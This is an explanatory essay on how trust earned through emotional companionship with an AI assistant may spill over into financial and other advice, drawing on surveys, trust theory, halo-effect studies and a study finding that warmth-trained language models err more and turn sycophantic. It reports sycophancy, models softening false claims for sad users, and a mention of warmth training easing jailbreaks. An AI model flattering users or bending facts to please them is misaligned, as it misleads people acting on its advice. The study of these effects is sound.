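# How Trust Earned in Emotional Companionship Carries Over to AI Advice in Unrelated Domains

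## What does it mean for trust in an AI companion to spill over?

Many people now use a single AI system for both emotional support and practical advice. Trust spillover here means the effect of the emotional conversations on how much a person believes the system and follows its advice about something else, such as money or health. The idea draws on older research into how people trust colleagues, experts and machines. Very few studies have tested it directly on AI companions, so most of the evidence comes from research on related questions.

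Suppose a 58-year-old man has spent most evenings for six weeks writing to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT about his divorce. The replies are patient and pick up details he mentioned days earlier, and he has begun to sleep better. One evening he asks whether he should move his pension savings out of a former employer's scheme and into an account he would manage himself. The assistant recommends the move in the same friendly tone. Whether he should do it depends on fees, tax and any guarantees he would give up, and he has not yet had a chance to find out how well the assistant handles those.

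The marriage and the pension are separate domains, meaning subject areas in which someone gives advice. His evening conversations are companionship use, which means talking to an AI for emotional support, company or personal sharing, on either a dedicated companion app or a general-purpose assistant. Trust is his belief or feeling that the assistant will serve him well in a matter where it could let him down. Reliance is acting on its advice. A researcher can observe his reliance by checking whether he transfers the money, but she has to ask him about his trust.

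A user's trust in an AI companion's advice often doesn't match how much he relies on it. He may believe the advice but never act on it, or doubt it and follow it anyway because he can't afford a human adviser. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) draws a similar distinction between trust and cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for harming him. Actions that look trusting can have other causes, so a study that records only choices measures something different from a study that records only ratings.

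Calibration is how closely trust in an adviser matches the adviser's actual accuracy, judged here separately for each domain. Suppose the assistant gives sound answers to nine in ten of the man's questions about dealing with his former wife, but to only six in ten of his questions about pensions. If he expects nine in ten from both, his trust is well calibrated on relationships but too high on pensions, so he risks overreliance there, which means following wrong advice. He would be showing global trust, which is a single level of trust in an adviser applied to whatever it says. Domain-specific trust would mean holding separate levels for the same assistant, higher for relationships than for pensions.

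Spillover is a change in trust or reliance in one domain caused by experience with the same adviser in another. It is hard to establish because we would have to compare the man's trust in the pension answer with the trust he would have had if he had never confided in the assistant, and nobody can observe both in one person. Global trust alone does not establish spillover, because he might have believed from the first day that computers are right about most things. Spillover can also lower trust, as when a clumsy reply on a bad night makes him doubt the assistant's sound financial advice. It can also improve calibration. If he began by distrusting an assistant that is in fact good on pensions, the weeks of talk could bring his trust closer to the assistant's actual reliability.

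### The grounds of trust

Mayer and colleagues proposed that people judge how trustworthy someone is by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a person influence within a specific domain. In their example, an employee is highly competent in a technical area but has little training in dealing with people, so a firm may trust him with the analysis but not with the first contact with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which someone seems to want to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit motive, as when a mentor helps a protégé without obligation or outside reward. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, and people infer it from consistent past conduct, others' reports, and whether actions match words.

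Mayer and colleagues wrote that "trust is domain specific" because ability, unlike the other qualities people trust in an adviser, is defined within a particular domain. A mentor's goodwill, for example, isn't limited to the subject he teaches. Trust in an adviser can therefore carry over only partly from one subject to another.

Emotional support is mainly evidence about benevolence, and that evidence is weaker for software than for a friend. Researchers call patient, caring replies warmth, and a company can train a system to produce them regardless of how accurate its other answers are. The company also earns money from the product, whereas benevolence in the 1995 model means goodwill beyond a profit motive. Weeks of support give mixed evidence about integrity. The man has seen that the assistant is consistent, but he may never have seen it tell him something he did not want to hear. If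 it has a habit of sycophancy (affirming or flattering the user beyond what the facts support), its agreeable record counts somewhat against it as a judge of his plans. He has also learned that it can follow a long story and respond sensibly to distress, which is a real ability but doesn't show whether it knows the rules on pension transfers.

McAllister's *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (1995) distinguishes cognitive trust, which is based on judgments of competence and reliability, from affective trust, which is based on feelings of care, closeness or security. Six weeks of consolation most directly build affective trust, but the pension question calls for cognitive trust.

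Trust could spill over in two ways. The man might come to think the assistant is knowledgeable because he likes it. This would be an instance of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait raises judgements of unrelated traits. Or he might follow its advice because he feels safe with it, without forming any view of its competence. In that case a questionnaire about competence would not detect his growing reliance, which is a reason to measure behaviour as well as collect ratings.

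### Companion and adviser in one system

Recent surveys suggest that many people use the same AI as both a confidant and a financial adviser, which is why the pension case matters. The headline numbers need careful interpretation, though.

On 2 September 2026 Elon University (2026) announced that 27% of US adults who use the internet "have significant emotional or social interactions" with large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots. The full report, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), uses a broader definition than that wording suggests. The 27% includes anyone who had used such a model in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, among them companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, romantic chat and "to amuse or entertain themselves". Entertainment was by far the most common. In the accompanying tables (Rainie and Husser,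 2026), 66% of these users had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss feelings and 20% when lonely. Since 32% of 27% is about 9%, roughly 9% of adult internet users had discussed their feelings with an AI. The share engaged in companionship use, as defined here, is between that figure and 27%.

The same tables show how many of these people also take other matters to AI. YouGov, the polling firm that ran the fieldwork in May, interviewed 4,268 adults to find 1,000 who qualified. Of those 1,000, 67% had ever used AI to explore questions of health or lifestyle, 41% major financial questions such as investments and big purchases, 30% legal matters and 11% how to vote. Because 53% regularly used only one chatbot, many of them probably confide in the same system they consult about money.

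The survey is less clear about how much they trust AI. Elon University reports that 46% had "complete" or "a lot" of trust in the information and advice they get from AI, but the question was about trust in general, so it doesn't show whether someone trusts AI more on one subject than another. Users did rate its helpfulness differently by subject, with 82% finding it very or moderately helpful for learning, 61% for talking about health problems, and 38% for romantic or sexual problems. Part of that gap may only reflect which subjects users had tried. While 71% agreed that AI gives them good advice, 36% agreed that it cares about their well-being. Many of these users therefore rate the advice well without believing that AI cares about them, so their trust in its financial answers may owe little to affection.

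Younger people show a similar mixture of uses. In November 2026, Gallup, working with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, published a survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт* (Antipov, 2026) gives the sample as 15,925. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Because 82% and 33% add up to 115%, at least 15% of the sample must have used AI for both information and company. Attachment varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland. Companion users also reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell which led to the other.

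Neither survey looks closely at how one person uses one chatbot. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Digital Companionship*. They surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 users of Replika, an app that its maker markets mainly for companionship, and interviewed 15 from each group. All had used their chatbot for more than three hours a week for at least a month. Asked to rank sixteen roles the chatbot might play, ChatGPT users put assistant and tool at the top and adviser third, while Replika users put friend first and adviser second. Some interviewees used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT.

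The study also measured affective and cognitive trust. One item for affective trust asked whether users would admit their worst mistakes to the chatbot, and one for cognitive trust asked whether they would take its advice about school and work. Replika users scored 1.2 standard deviations higher than the other group on affective trust (5.74 against 4.03), but the two groups scored almost the same on cognitive trust (4.56 and 4.49).

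Replika's users felt much closer to their chatbot but rated it no more competent, which seems to count against spillover. The result could also support spillover. If Replika gives worse advice about school and work, equal ratings would mean that its users overrate it, perhaps because they are fond of it. The comparison cannot show which reading is right, because the researchers did not test the accuracy of either chatbot and people had chosen for themselves which one to use.

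Manoli and colleagues also use "spillover", but in a different sense. They found that users' views of their own chatbot correlated with their views of AI in general. For example, people who would grant their chatbot rights tended to favour rights for AI systems at large. This is generalisation from one system to many, whereas the pension case concerns a single system and two domains.

### What can pass for spillover

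Suppose a survey found that people who confide in an AI follow its financial advice more often. Spillover is one possible explanation, but there are several others.

One is a generally trusting disposition. Mayer and colleagues call it propensity to trust and treat it as a stable trait that people bring to every adviser before they know anything about them. An older questionnaire measures it with items such as whether parents can usually be relied on to keep their promises. A man high in this trait might confide readily, and he might also have followed the pension advice on his first evening with the assistant. The Replika users in the 2026 study had somewhat more positive attitudes to AI in general than the ChatGPT users and were more inclined to see human qualities in robots. These traits may have led them to Replika in the first place. Evidence of spillover therefore has to be a change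 within a person, or a difference between groups that were alike at the start.

Frequent use is a more ordinary explanation. Rainie and Husser report that 66% of adults who used AI chatbots daily met the survey's definition of a companion user, compared with 30% of those who used them a few times a year. Heavy users ask more questions of every sort, so they will act on more financial answers even if they don't accept a larger share of them. They have also had more chances to check the system's work, and someone who trusts its pension advice because its earlier pension advice turned out well has learned from experience in that domain. To separate the effects of frequent use from spillover, a researcher could compare people who confide in the assistant with people who talk to it for just as long about neutral tasks, and measure the proportion of advice each group follows.

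A good mood is hard to distinguish from trust because the conversation itself causes it. In the Elon survey, 77% said they often or sometimes feel better after interacting with AI. A person who has just been comforted may be more receptive to advice from any source, in which case the effect is temporary and has little to do with trust in the assistant. A researcher could test for this by giving some participants the same pension advice from an unfamiliar source, such as a bank leaflet, right after the conversation, and by asking others again several days later. If the leaflet gains as much trust as the assistant, or if the gain has disappeared by the end of the week, mood is the better explanation. Surveys that question people only once cannot make these comparisons, so experiments such as a month-long UK trial of emotional conversation with an AI are more relevant.

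## When is it reasonable to carry trust from one domain to another?

It is reasonable to carry trust from one domain to another when whatever made the adviser reliable in the first also applies in the second. Someone who has watched a colleague admit mistakes about budgets has some reason to expect her to be candid about hiring, but little reason to think she knows employment law. The man asking his assistant about his pension is in a similar position, except that it has mostly given him comfort. How much his six weeks of conversation should count is partly a statistical question, but the answer begins with the checks people make on anything they hear.

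### How people check what they are told

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. People gain a great deal from believing each other, but a speaker may be mistaken or want to mislead. The paper compares communication to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust each other not to collide because each watches where the others are going, usually without noticing. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with trusting people most of the time.

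Some of the checks concern the source. Sperber and colleagues, like Mayer and colleagues, look for competence and benevolence, though benevolence here means only that the speaker intends to share what she knows. Both can vary. In their example, Joan is generally a good guide to Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell. Ideally, a listener would adjust trust to the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues accept that this takes effort and that people often rely on a general impression instead. They cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants rated the trustworthiness of faces after seeing photographs of them for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit, so people form the impression almost at once, whether or not it is right.

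Listeners can also check the content of a statement, because understanding it requires them to recall related beliefs, which may contradict it. If you think Gil is a doctor and Lucy tells you he is 22, you have to doubt either what Lucy says or your belief that he is a doctor. A speaker who expects resistance can also give reasons. The listener can then weigh the argument and accept its conclusion without relying on the speaker's word.

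The man knows very little about pension transfers. If the assistant wrongly told him that he would lose no guarantees by leaving the old scheme, nothing he believes would contradict it. People are least able to check advice where they most need it, so he has to rely on his impression of the assistant, which comes from conversations about his marriage.

People may also check information less carefully when they trust its source. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment by Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from a fictitious survey of a small town. They were better at spotting unjustified conclusions when the speaker was a corrupt local politician than when he was a highly regarded member of the community. The speaker made no significant difference when the conclusions were justified. The experiment did not involve AI or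 affection, but it suggests that the man's good opinion of his assistant could lead him to check its advice less carefully than he would a stranger's.

### Do the checks work?

In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, 2021), the communication researcher Timothy Levine summarises his truth-default theory, in which people believe what they hear until something triggers suspicion. His favourite evidence comes from psychology experiments, where researchers often plant assistants who pose as ordinary participants, and the real participants almost never suspect them.

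People do little better when researchers ask them to look for lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* cites a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies in which untrained people classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they leaned towards answering "true". Being more trusting doesn't seem to change how well people do this. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments*, recent replications found that more trusting people believe more statements but are no better at telling lies from truths.

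The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made an earlier version of the argument, which Sperber and colleagues had already answered. Gilbert and his colleagues gave participants sentences about the meaning of supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true, as though belief came first and doubt had to be added. Sperber and colleagues reply that nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so participants had no reason to make the effort. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic belief disappeared. Another difficulty for the argument is that a listener who isn't monitoring at all would have no way to notice when to become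 suspicious.

Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, goes further in his book *Not Born Yesterday*, writing that "by default we veer on the side of being resistant to new ideas" (quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people are closer to stubborn than to gullible. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites supporting evidence from a meta-analysis on online information, in which more than 190,000 participants rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict agrees that critics exaggerate people's gullibility, but is not persuaded that vigilance makes successful deception rare.

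Levine and Mercier disagree less than they seem to, because they have different situations in mind. Mercier describes people resisting messages that conflict with what they already think or plan. In a typical lie-detection study, participants hear a stranger talk about something they have no opinion on. A man with no opinion on pension transfers is closer to Levine's participants, but he has a lot of money at stake, and Hasson's results suggest that people examine a claim more carefully when it matters to them.

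The philosopher Kourken Michaelian challenges the vigilance account more directly. In *The Evolution of Testimony* (Michaelian, 2013), he argues that what people tell each other is reliable mainly because most speakers are honest most of the time. He grants that listeners watch for deception but, citing the 54% figure, denies that they often catch it. He also thinks that Sperber and colleagues misread their own evidence. The photograph study showed that people form impressions quickly, but it did not test whether the impressions were accurate. In experiments with young children, the researchers either told the children that a puppet was mean or let them watch it make mistakes. The children's later caution shows that they use evidence about a source once they have it, but not that they can find it for themselves.

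Sperber (2013), in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant*, replied that the honesty Michaelian relies on is largely an effect of listeners' vigilance. People who expect others to check what they say have a reason to tell the truth. If Sperber is right, his reply is less reassuring about a chatbot than about a colleague. A colleague who gives bad advice may have to face the person he misled, and may lose his reputation among people they both know. A user whose assistant misleads him in a private conversation can complain or stop paying, but only if he discovers the mistake, which could take twenty years if the advice was about a pension.

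In the pension case, an assistant that gets the transfer rules wrong has usually made an error rather than lied, and Michaelian leaves open how well people detect incompetence. He suspects that watching for incompetence matters little, since most people form mostly accurate beliefs. That is plausible for everyday facts, but much less so for specialised ones such as pension law.

Joseph Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, presents evidence that people judge competence badly. In one study he cites, adults and even children rated political candidates' competence from photographs, and their ratings predicted election results with over 70% accuracy. Since facial appearance does not predict intelligence, voters seem to choose partly on looks. Shieber concludes that people are vigilant, but mostly about social status rather than truth.

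That conclusion is too strong for people who have more to go on than a photograph. In experiments by Clément and colleagues, which both sides of the debate cite, four- and five-year-olds preferred a puppet that had given right answers to one that had given strange ones. People seem able to use a track record when they have one, and to rely on poor signs when they don't. Levine's practical advice fits this. He finds that people detect lies much better when they can check facts, consider motives and draw on what they already know, and that demeanour, the overall impression a speaker gives, is a weak guide. An assistant's warmth is part of its demeanour, and the man has no track record of its pension advice to weigh against that warmth.

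### Which grounds for trust carry over?

Trust in an adviser's honesty and goodwill is the most reasonable to carry over, since neither is tied to a subject. Sperber and colleagues suggest that some people adopt a policy of being trustworthy because a good reputation benefits them in the long run, even if honesty sometimes puts them at a disadvantage. A general judgement of such a person's character has a real basis. Michaelian objects that most people are honest, so their policies differ little. If nearly all advisers are honest, finding that one of them is honest barely changes what to expect.

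Goodwill can fail to carry over when incentives change, as they do for Joan when she is selling a print. A company might gain nothing from its assistant's answers about a divorce but earn commission when users open investment accounts. The man would then be wrong to assume that advice about his savings is as disinterested as advice about his marriage, even if the tone is the same.

Candour is different because an assistant's willingness to tell users they are wrong probably depends a good deal on its general training. Its behaviour on one subject is therefore some guide to its behaviour on another. This is an inference about training, not a measured result. If it is right, the man learned most about the assistant's candour on the evenings when it disagreed with him. If he described a quarrel and the assistant pointed out that his former wife had a fair complaint, that would be modest evidence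 that it would also tell him if a pension plan was bad.

Competence carries over from one domain to another only as far as the same abilities or habits produce it in both. A good doctor's habit of checking before she speaks may help her with a tax form, but her medical knowledge won't. An AI assistant uses much the same language and reasoning abilities to answer every question, so one that often misreads questions about marriage will probably misread some about pensions. Accuracy also depends on things specific to each domain. When advising on a pension transfer, the assistant may rely on another country's rules or rules that have since changed, or it may not ask whether the old scheme guarantees an income for life. Advice about a marriage is also hard to check for accuracy, because there is seldom an agreed answer to compare it with.

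### How much should competence carry over?

A simple model makes the reasoning about competence exact. Call the domain in which someone has seen an adviser perform A and the new domain B. Then

expected accuracy in B = average + ρ × (observed accuracy in A − average)

Here "average" is the mean accuracy of advisers of this sort, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in their accuracy that is common to all domains.

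The formula follows from splitting each adviser's accuracy into the average, a general part that is the same in every domain, and a specific part that varies by domain. If the general and specific parts are independent, ρ is the variance of the general part divided by the sum of their variances. When an adviser beats the average in A, a fraction ρ of the lead comes, on average, from the general part, and only that fraction can be expected to reappear in B.

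Suppose that assistants are right 70% of the time on average and that the man's assistant has been right 90% of the time in A, 20 points above average. If ρ is 0.2, he should expect 70 + 0.2 × 20 = 74% in B. If ρ is 1, all the variation is common to both domains and he should expect 90%. If ρ is 0, his experience in A doesn't help him predict accuracy in B and he should expect 70%. A person with global trust expects the same accuracy everywhere, which amounts to assuming that ρ is 1.

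The model assumes that accuracy has the same average and spread in both domains, and that the record in A is long enough to show the assistant's true accuracy there. A short record deserves less weight. Suppose assistants' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points around the 70% average, and the man has checked only ten answers and found nine right. Chance then adds about twice as much variance to the record as real differences between assistants do, so only a third of the 20-point lead should count. He should expect about 71% accuracy in the other domain if ρ is 0.2, and only about 77% even if ρ is 1.

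ρ also depends on which advisers are compared. Among all chatbots released in the past five years, some are better than others at nearly everything, so ρ is probably high. The leading assistants of a single year vary less in overall ability, and more of the difference between them may be specific to a domain. Someone choosing between two leading assistants should therefore give less weight to a good record on another subject than someone who doesn't yet know whether a system is any good.

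A reasonable expectation can still be wrong. The assistant in the running example gives sound answers to 60% of pension questions, so a careful user who expected 74% would overestimate it by 14 points. He would be closer than someone who expected 90%, but he would need evidence about its pension answers to reach 60%. Experiments on AI assistants, described later, measure how far people's expectations carry over between tasks.

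### Is a warm assistant more likely to be accurate?

The formula requires a record of accuracy in A, which companionship use mostly doesn't provide. The man has observed only warmth, so what he can infer about pensions depends on how warmth and accuracy are correlated among assistants. If the correlation is positive, a kind assistant is more likely than a curt one to give accurate pension advice, and less likely if it is negative.

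Suppose the correlation between an assistant's warmth and its accuracy on pensions is r, and accuracy still has an average of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 points. An assistant two standard deviations warmer than average would then have an expected accuracy of 70 + r × 2 × 10, which is 76% if r is 0.3, 70% if r is 0, and 64% if r is −0.3. Unless the correlation is strong, great warmth would justify only a small adjustment to expected accuracy, and that adjustment could be up or down.

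The most relevant evidence comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study published in *Nature*. The researchers trained five language models to give warmer replies. The models were GPT-4o and four with freely available weights, the smallest of which was Llama-8b. The training data came from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy, and the researchers trained the models on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

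They then compared each warm model with its original on four kinds of question. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a question about whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

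The researchers repeated the questions, adding a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the user's message. Some of these additions considerably widened the gap between the warm and original models.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
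| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract gives the rise in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, as did the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The averages in the table are at or below the bottom of that range, so the range must describe particular models and conditions rather than a typical question. About 7 points is the better estimate for a plain factual question. That is still large compared with the original models' error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

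The man's question resembles the harder cases in the table because he is unhappy, may well mention it, and may already think moving the money is a good idea. But the experiment put the sad remark in the same message as the question and did not test the effect of weeks of conversation. Expressions of closeness to the model, which are perhaps more typical of companionship use, made no significant difference to the gap.

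Several controls make it likely that warmth training caused the errors. The team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. Warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A good score on those tests would therefore have been a poor guide to how often a warm model was wrong in open conversation. This is a small example of how accuracy on one kind of task can fail to carry over to another, even within the same system.

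The result is weaker evidence about assistants that are warm for other reasons. Ibrahim and colleagues measured what happens to a given model when someone makes it warmer in a particular way, but the man needs to know whether warm assistants are less accurate than cool ones among the products he might use. A company with a large budget may build an assistant that is both friendlier and more accurate than a small rival's. Warmth and accuracy would then be positively correlated across the market, even though warmth training lowered accuracy in each model.

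The loss of accuracy also depends on how the warmth is produced. When the researchers instructed three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, accuracy fell by a smaller amount and less consistently. They do not claim that every method would have the same effect. One of their explanations for the loss is that people often soften the truth to be kind, so models learn from human writing that warmth and evasion go together. Another is that the people who rate models' answers during training may reward warmth over correctness. If either is right, developers might avoid the loss by training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies.

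Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, meaning to trick into producing harmful material. Using four models, they tested whether empathy itself or the choice of training examples caused this. They rewrote the users' messages in the training data to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. This made the models harder to jailbreak, which suggests that at least part of the problem comes from the examples. However, they were studying safety, and a model that resists manipulation may still get pension rules wrong. The claim that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak is also hard to square with the Oxford results, in which warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

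All five models in the Oxford study date from 2024, several generations before the assistants people use at the end of 2026, and developers may since have changed how they train for warmth. None of the study's tests covered personal finance. To estimate the correlation the man needs, a researcher could have users rate the warmth of current assistants and then test the same assistants on pension questions with known answers. Without such figures, he has no good reason to judge his assistant's pension advice much better or worse than average because the assistant is kind.

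## Do people judge a human adviser domain by domain?

People judge human advisers partly domain by domain. In experiments, they usually notice who is good at the task, but they also tend to give extra credit to someone they like or agree with for unrelated reasons. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century, mostly by having participants judge strangers they saw for a few minutes. The findings therefore apply only indirectly to a man who has confided in the same assistant for six weeks.

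### The halo effect

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike defined the halo effect in 1920, drawing on ratings of military personnel. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, gives some of his figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, his scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with his scores for leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Eight judges also rated the same men on general ability as officers and on flying, and these scores correlated at 0.67 on average, although flying is a very specialised skill. Thorndike thought that raters see a person "in general as rather good or rather inferior" and let that feeling colour everything else, in a passage that Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009) quote in *You want to appear competent?*

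High correlations like these don't prove that the judges made a mistake, because intelligent men may really be better leaders. Researchers call a real link between two qualities true halo, and any extra correlation that a rater adds illusory halo. According to *Nature and consequences of halo error*, studies had so often failed to separate the two that applied researchers should stop using halo measures for a time. *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* separated them in an experiment, using videotapes in which the true correlations between the rated qualities varied widely. Participants overestimated the correlations only when the true ones were small. There is no good evidence of a strong link between an assistant's warmth and its accuracy on pensions, so this is a case where people may imagine one.

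Researchers have to create a general impression themselves to show that it changes specific judgements. For *The Halo Effect* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson filmed two seven-minute interviews with the same psychology lecturer, a Belgian who spoke English with a pronounced accent. He was friendly and welcomed discussion in one interview, but in the other he was cold and explained that he set weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students at the University of Michigan watched one of the films. They rated how much they would like him as a teacher on an eight-point scale, and the average was 5.48 for the warm film and 3.18 for the cold one.

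Most students who saw the warm lecturer found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. About half of those who saw the warm lecturer liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of those who saw the cold one did not. He might have smiled more in the warm film, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students. These students' ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two films. The silent films could not show whether he had softened his accent in the friendly interview.

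The students did not realise that how much they liked the lecturer had affected their ratings. When the researchers asked some of them whether it had, most said no. They asked others the reverse, whether his looks, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold film believed that these had made them dislike him. If people are this unaware of the effect, there is little point in asking the man whether his fondness for the assistant has affected his view of its pension advice, because he could sincerely say no and be wrong.

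The experiment is limited as evidence about advice. It used a single lecturer, and no one seems to have published a direct replication with an analysis fixed in advance (a preregistered one). The students also rated how appealing he was, not how much he knew. An earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, comes closer to measuring judgments of competence. Male students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they believed the writer was an attractive woman rather than an unattractive one, especially if the essay was poor. *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* reports that students who expected a lecturer to be warm rated him a more effective teacher than students who expected him to be cold. It made no difference whether they thought he taught physical education or social psychology. Warmth is arguably part of good teaching, though, so some of the difference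 may reflect a real link between the two qualities (true halo).

Nisbett and Wilson tried to demonstrate a strong form of the effect, in which an impression changes how people judge things they can see for themselves. They took for granted a weaker form, in which people who like someone assume his unknown qualities are good too. The weaker form is enough in the pension case, because the man has so little information to judge by.

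### Political agreement and skill at an unrelated task

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, tested more directly whether opinions formed in one domain affect reliance in another. They recruited US adults online and asked them to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". There was no rule to discover, so participants were right about half the time. After each answer they saw what one of four "sources" had answered, and then learned who was correct. The researchers described the sources as earlier participants, but they were computer programs.

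Between shapes, participants said whether they agreed with political statements, such as that lowering the voting age would interest young people in politics, and then saw the source's opinion. Two sources agreed with the participant 80% of the time and two agreed 20% of the time. Within each pair, one source sorted 80% of the shapes correctly and the other sorted 50% correctly, no better than guessing. By the end of this stage, participants had seen each source sort 20 shapes and respond to 20 political statements.

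Participants then had to show that they knew which sources were more similar to them. Of the 154 who had started, 97 passed, and they rated each source's competence at the shape task before sorting 120 new shapes. For each shape they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer and could change their own. The researchers had told them that their bonus would depend on performance, so they had a reason to consult whoever was most accurate. A second sample, in which 101 of 186 people passed, did almost the same experiment.

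The table gives the result for the first sample and then the second. Someone with no preference would have consulted each source on 25% of trials.

| Source | Competence rating (0 to 100) | Share of trials on which participants consulted it | How often participants changed their answer when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed on politics, 80% accurate | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% | 62%, 58% |
| Agreed on politics, 50% accurate | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% | 57%, 45% |
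| Disagreed on politics, 80% accurate | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% | 58%, 52% |
| Disagreed on politics, 50% accurate | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% | 42%, 41% |

In both samples, participants rated a like-minded source that was guessing as more competent than an accurate source that disagreed with them about politics. In the first sample, they also consulted the like-minded guesser more often, on 30% of trials against 24%. The gap in the second sample, 27% against 23%, was small enough to be due to chance. The claim that people would rather hear from a like-minded guesser than from an expert who disagrees with them therefore depends on the first sample. There is firmer evidence that political agreement in general raised both the competence ratings and the number of consultations, since it did so in both samples, though it was unrelated to skill at the task.

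Participants also learned something about the sources' skill. Averaged across the table, accuracy raised a source's competence rating by about 6.5 points in the first sample and 4.5 in the second, while political agreement raised it by about 12.5 and 9.5. The sources also differed twice as much in political agreement (80% against 20%) as in accuracy (80% against 50%), so participants gave the two about equal weight per percentage point of difference, even though political agreement was irrelevant to skill.

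A source's record of accuracy mattered more once participants had heard its answer, and it then influenced them at least as much as political agreement did. Accuracy raised their willingness to change their own answers by about 10 percentage points in the first sample and 12 in the second, compared with 9.5 and 5 for political agreement. Changing an answer is the closest measure of reliance in the experiment.

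Marks and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. About 40% of the effect of politics on whom people consulted, and nearly all of its effect on whether they changed their answers, passed through their ratings of the sources' competence. This fits the halo effect, since participants seem to have believed that like-minded sources were better at sorting shapes. Something else must explain the rest of the effect on whom they consulted, perhaps that it is more pleasant to hear from someone who agrees with you. The man with the pension could be influenced in both ways too. The analysis is only suggestive, however, because the researchers measured the ratings without manipulating them. Liking a source could have both raised its rating and made people consult it.

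The learning test may have exaggerated the effect of politics, because it kept the participants who had noticed which sources shared their views. It excluded more than a third of the first sample and nearly half of the second. No similar test checked whether participants had noticed which sources were accurate.

Part of the spillover may also have been reasonable. Many of the political statements were claims about cause and effect. A participant confident in her own opinions will think a source that shares them is usually right, and she may infer that it is a good judge of other things. That inference has some value if skill is partly general, but she should have relied on it less after watching the source sort 20 shapes.

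People may also give an adviser less credit for being right when they disagree with the adviser's judgement. Marks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Boorman and colleagues in which participants judged financial assets while watching other people do the same. Participants gave others considerable credit for correct judgements they agreed with, but hardly any for those they disagreed with. Users might likewise give a sycophantic assistant more credit for each correct answer because it agrees with them, but this is a guess, since nobody in the experiment was using an AI.

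The 2019 study's main limit for the pension case is that it tested political similarity, not emotional closeness. Participants saw the sources only as pictures of animals, and never talked to them or received comfort from them. Politics also arouses dislike, and because every source had known political views, we can't tell whether participants overrated those who agreed with them or underrated those who disagreed. An assistant that has listened to a man's troubles may benefit from his affection, but the pension case has no disliked opponent unless he compares the assistant with an adviser he resents. Marks and colleagues expected shared hobbies or musical tastes to have similar effects, but they did not test this.

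### Is trustworthiness more persuasive than expertise?

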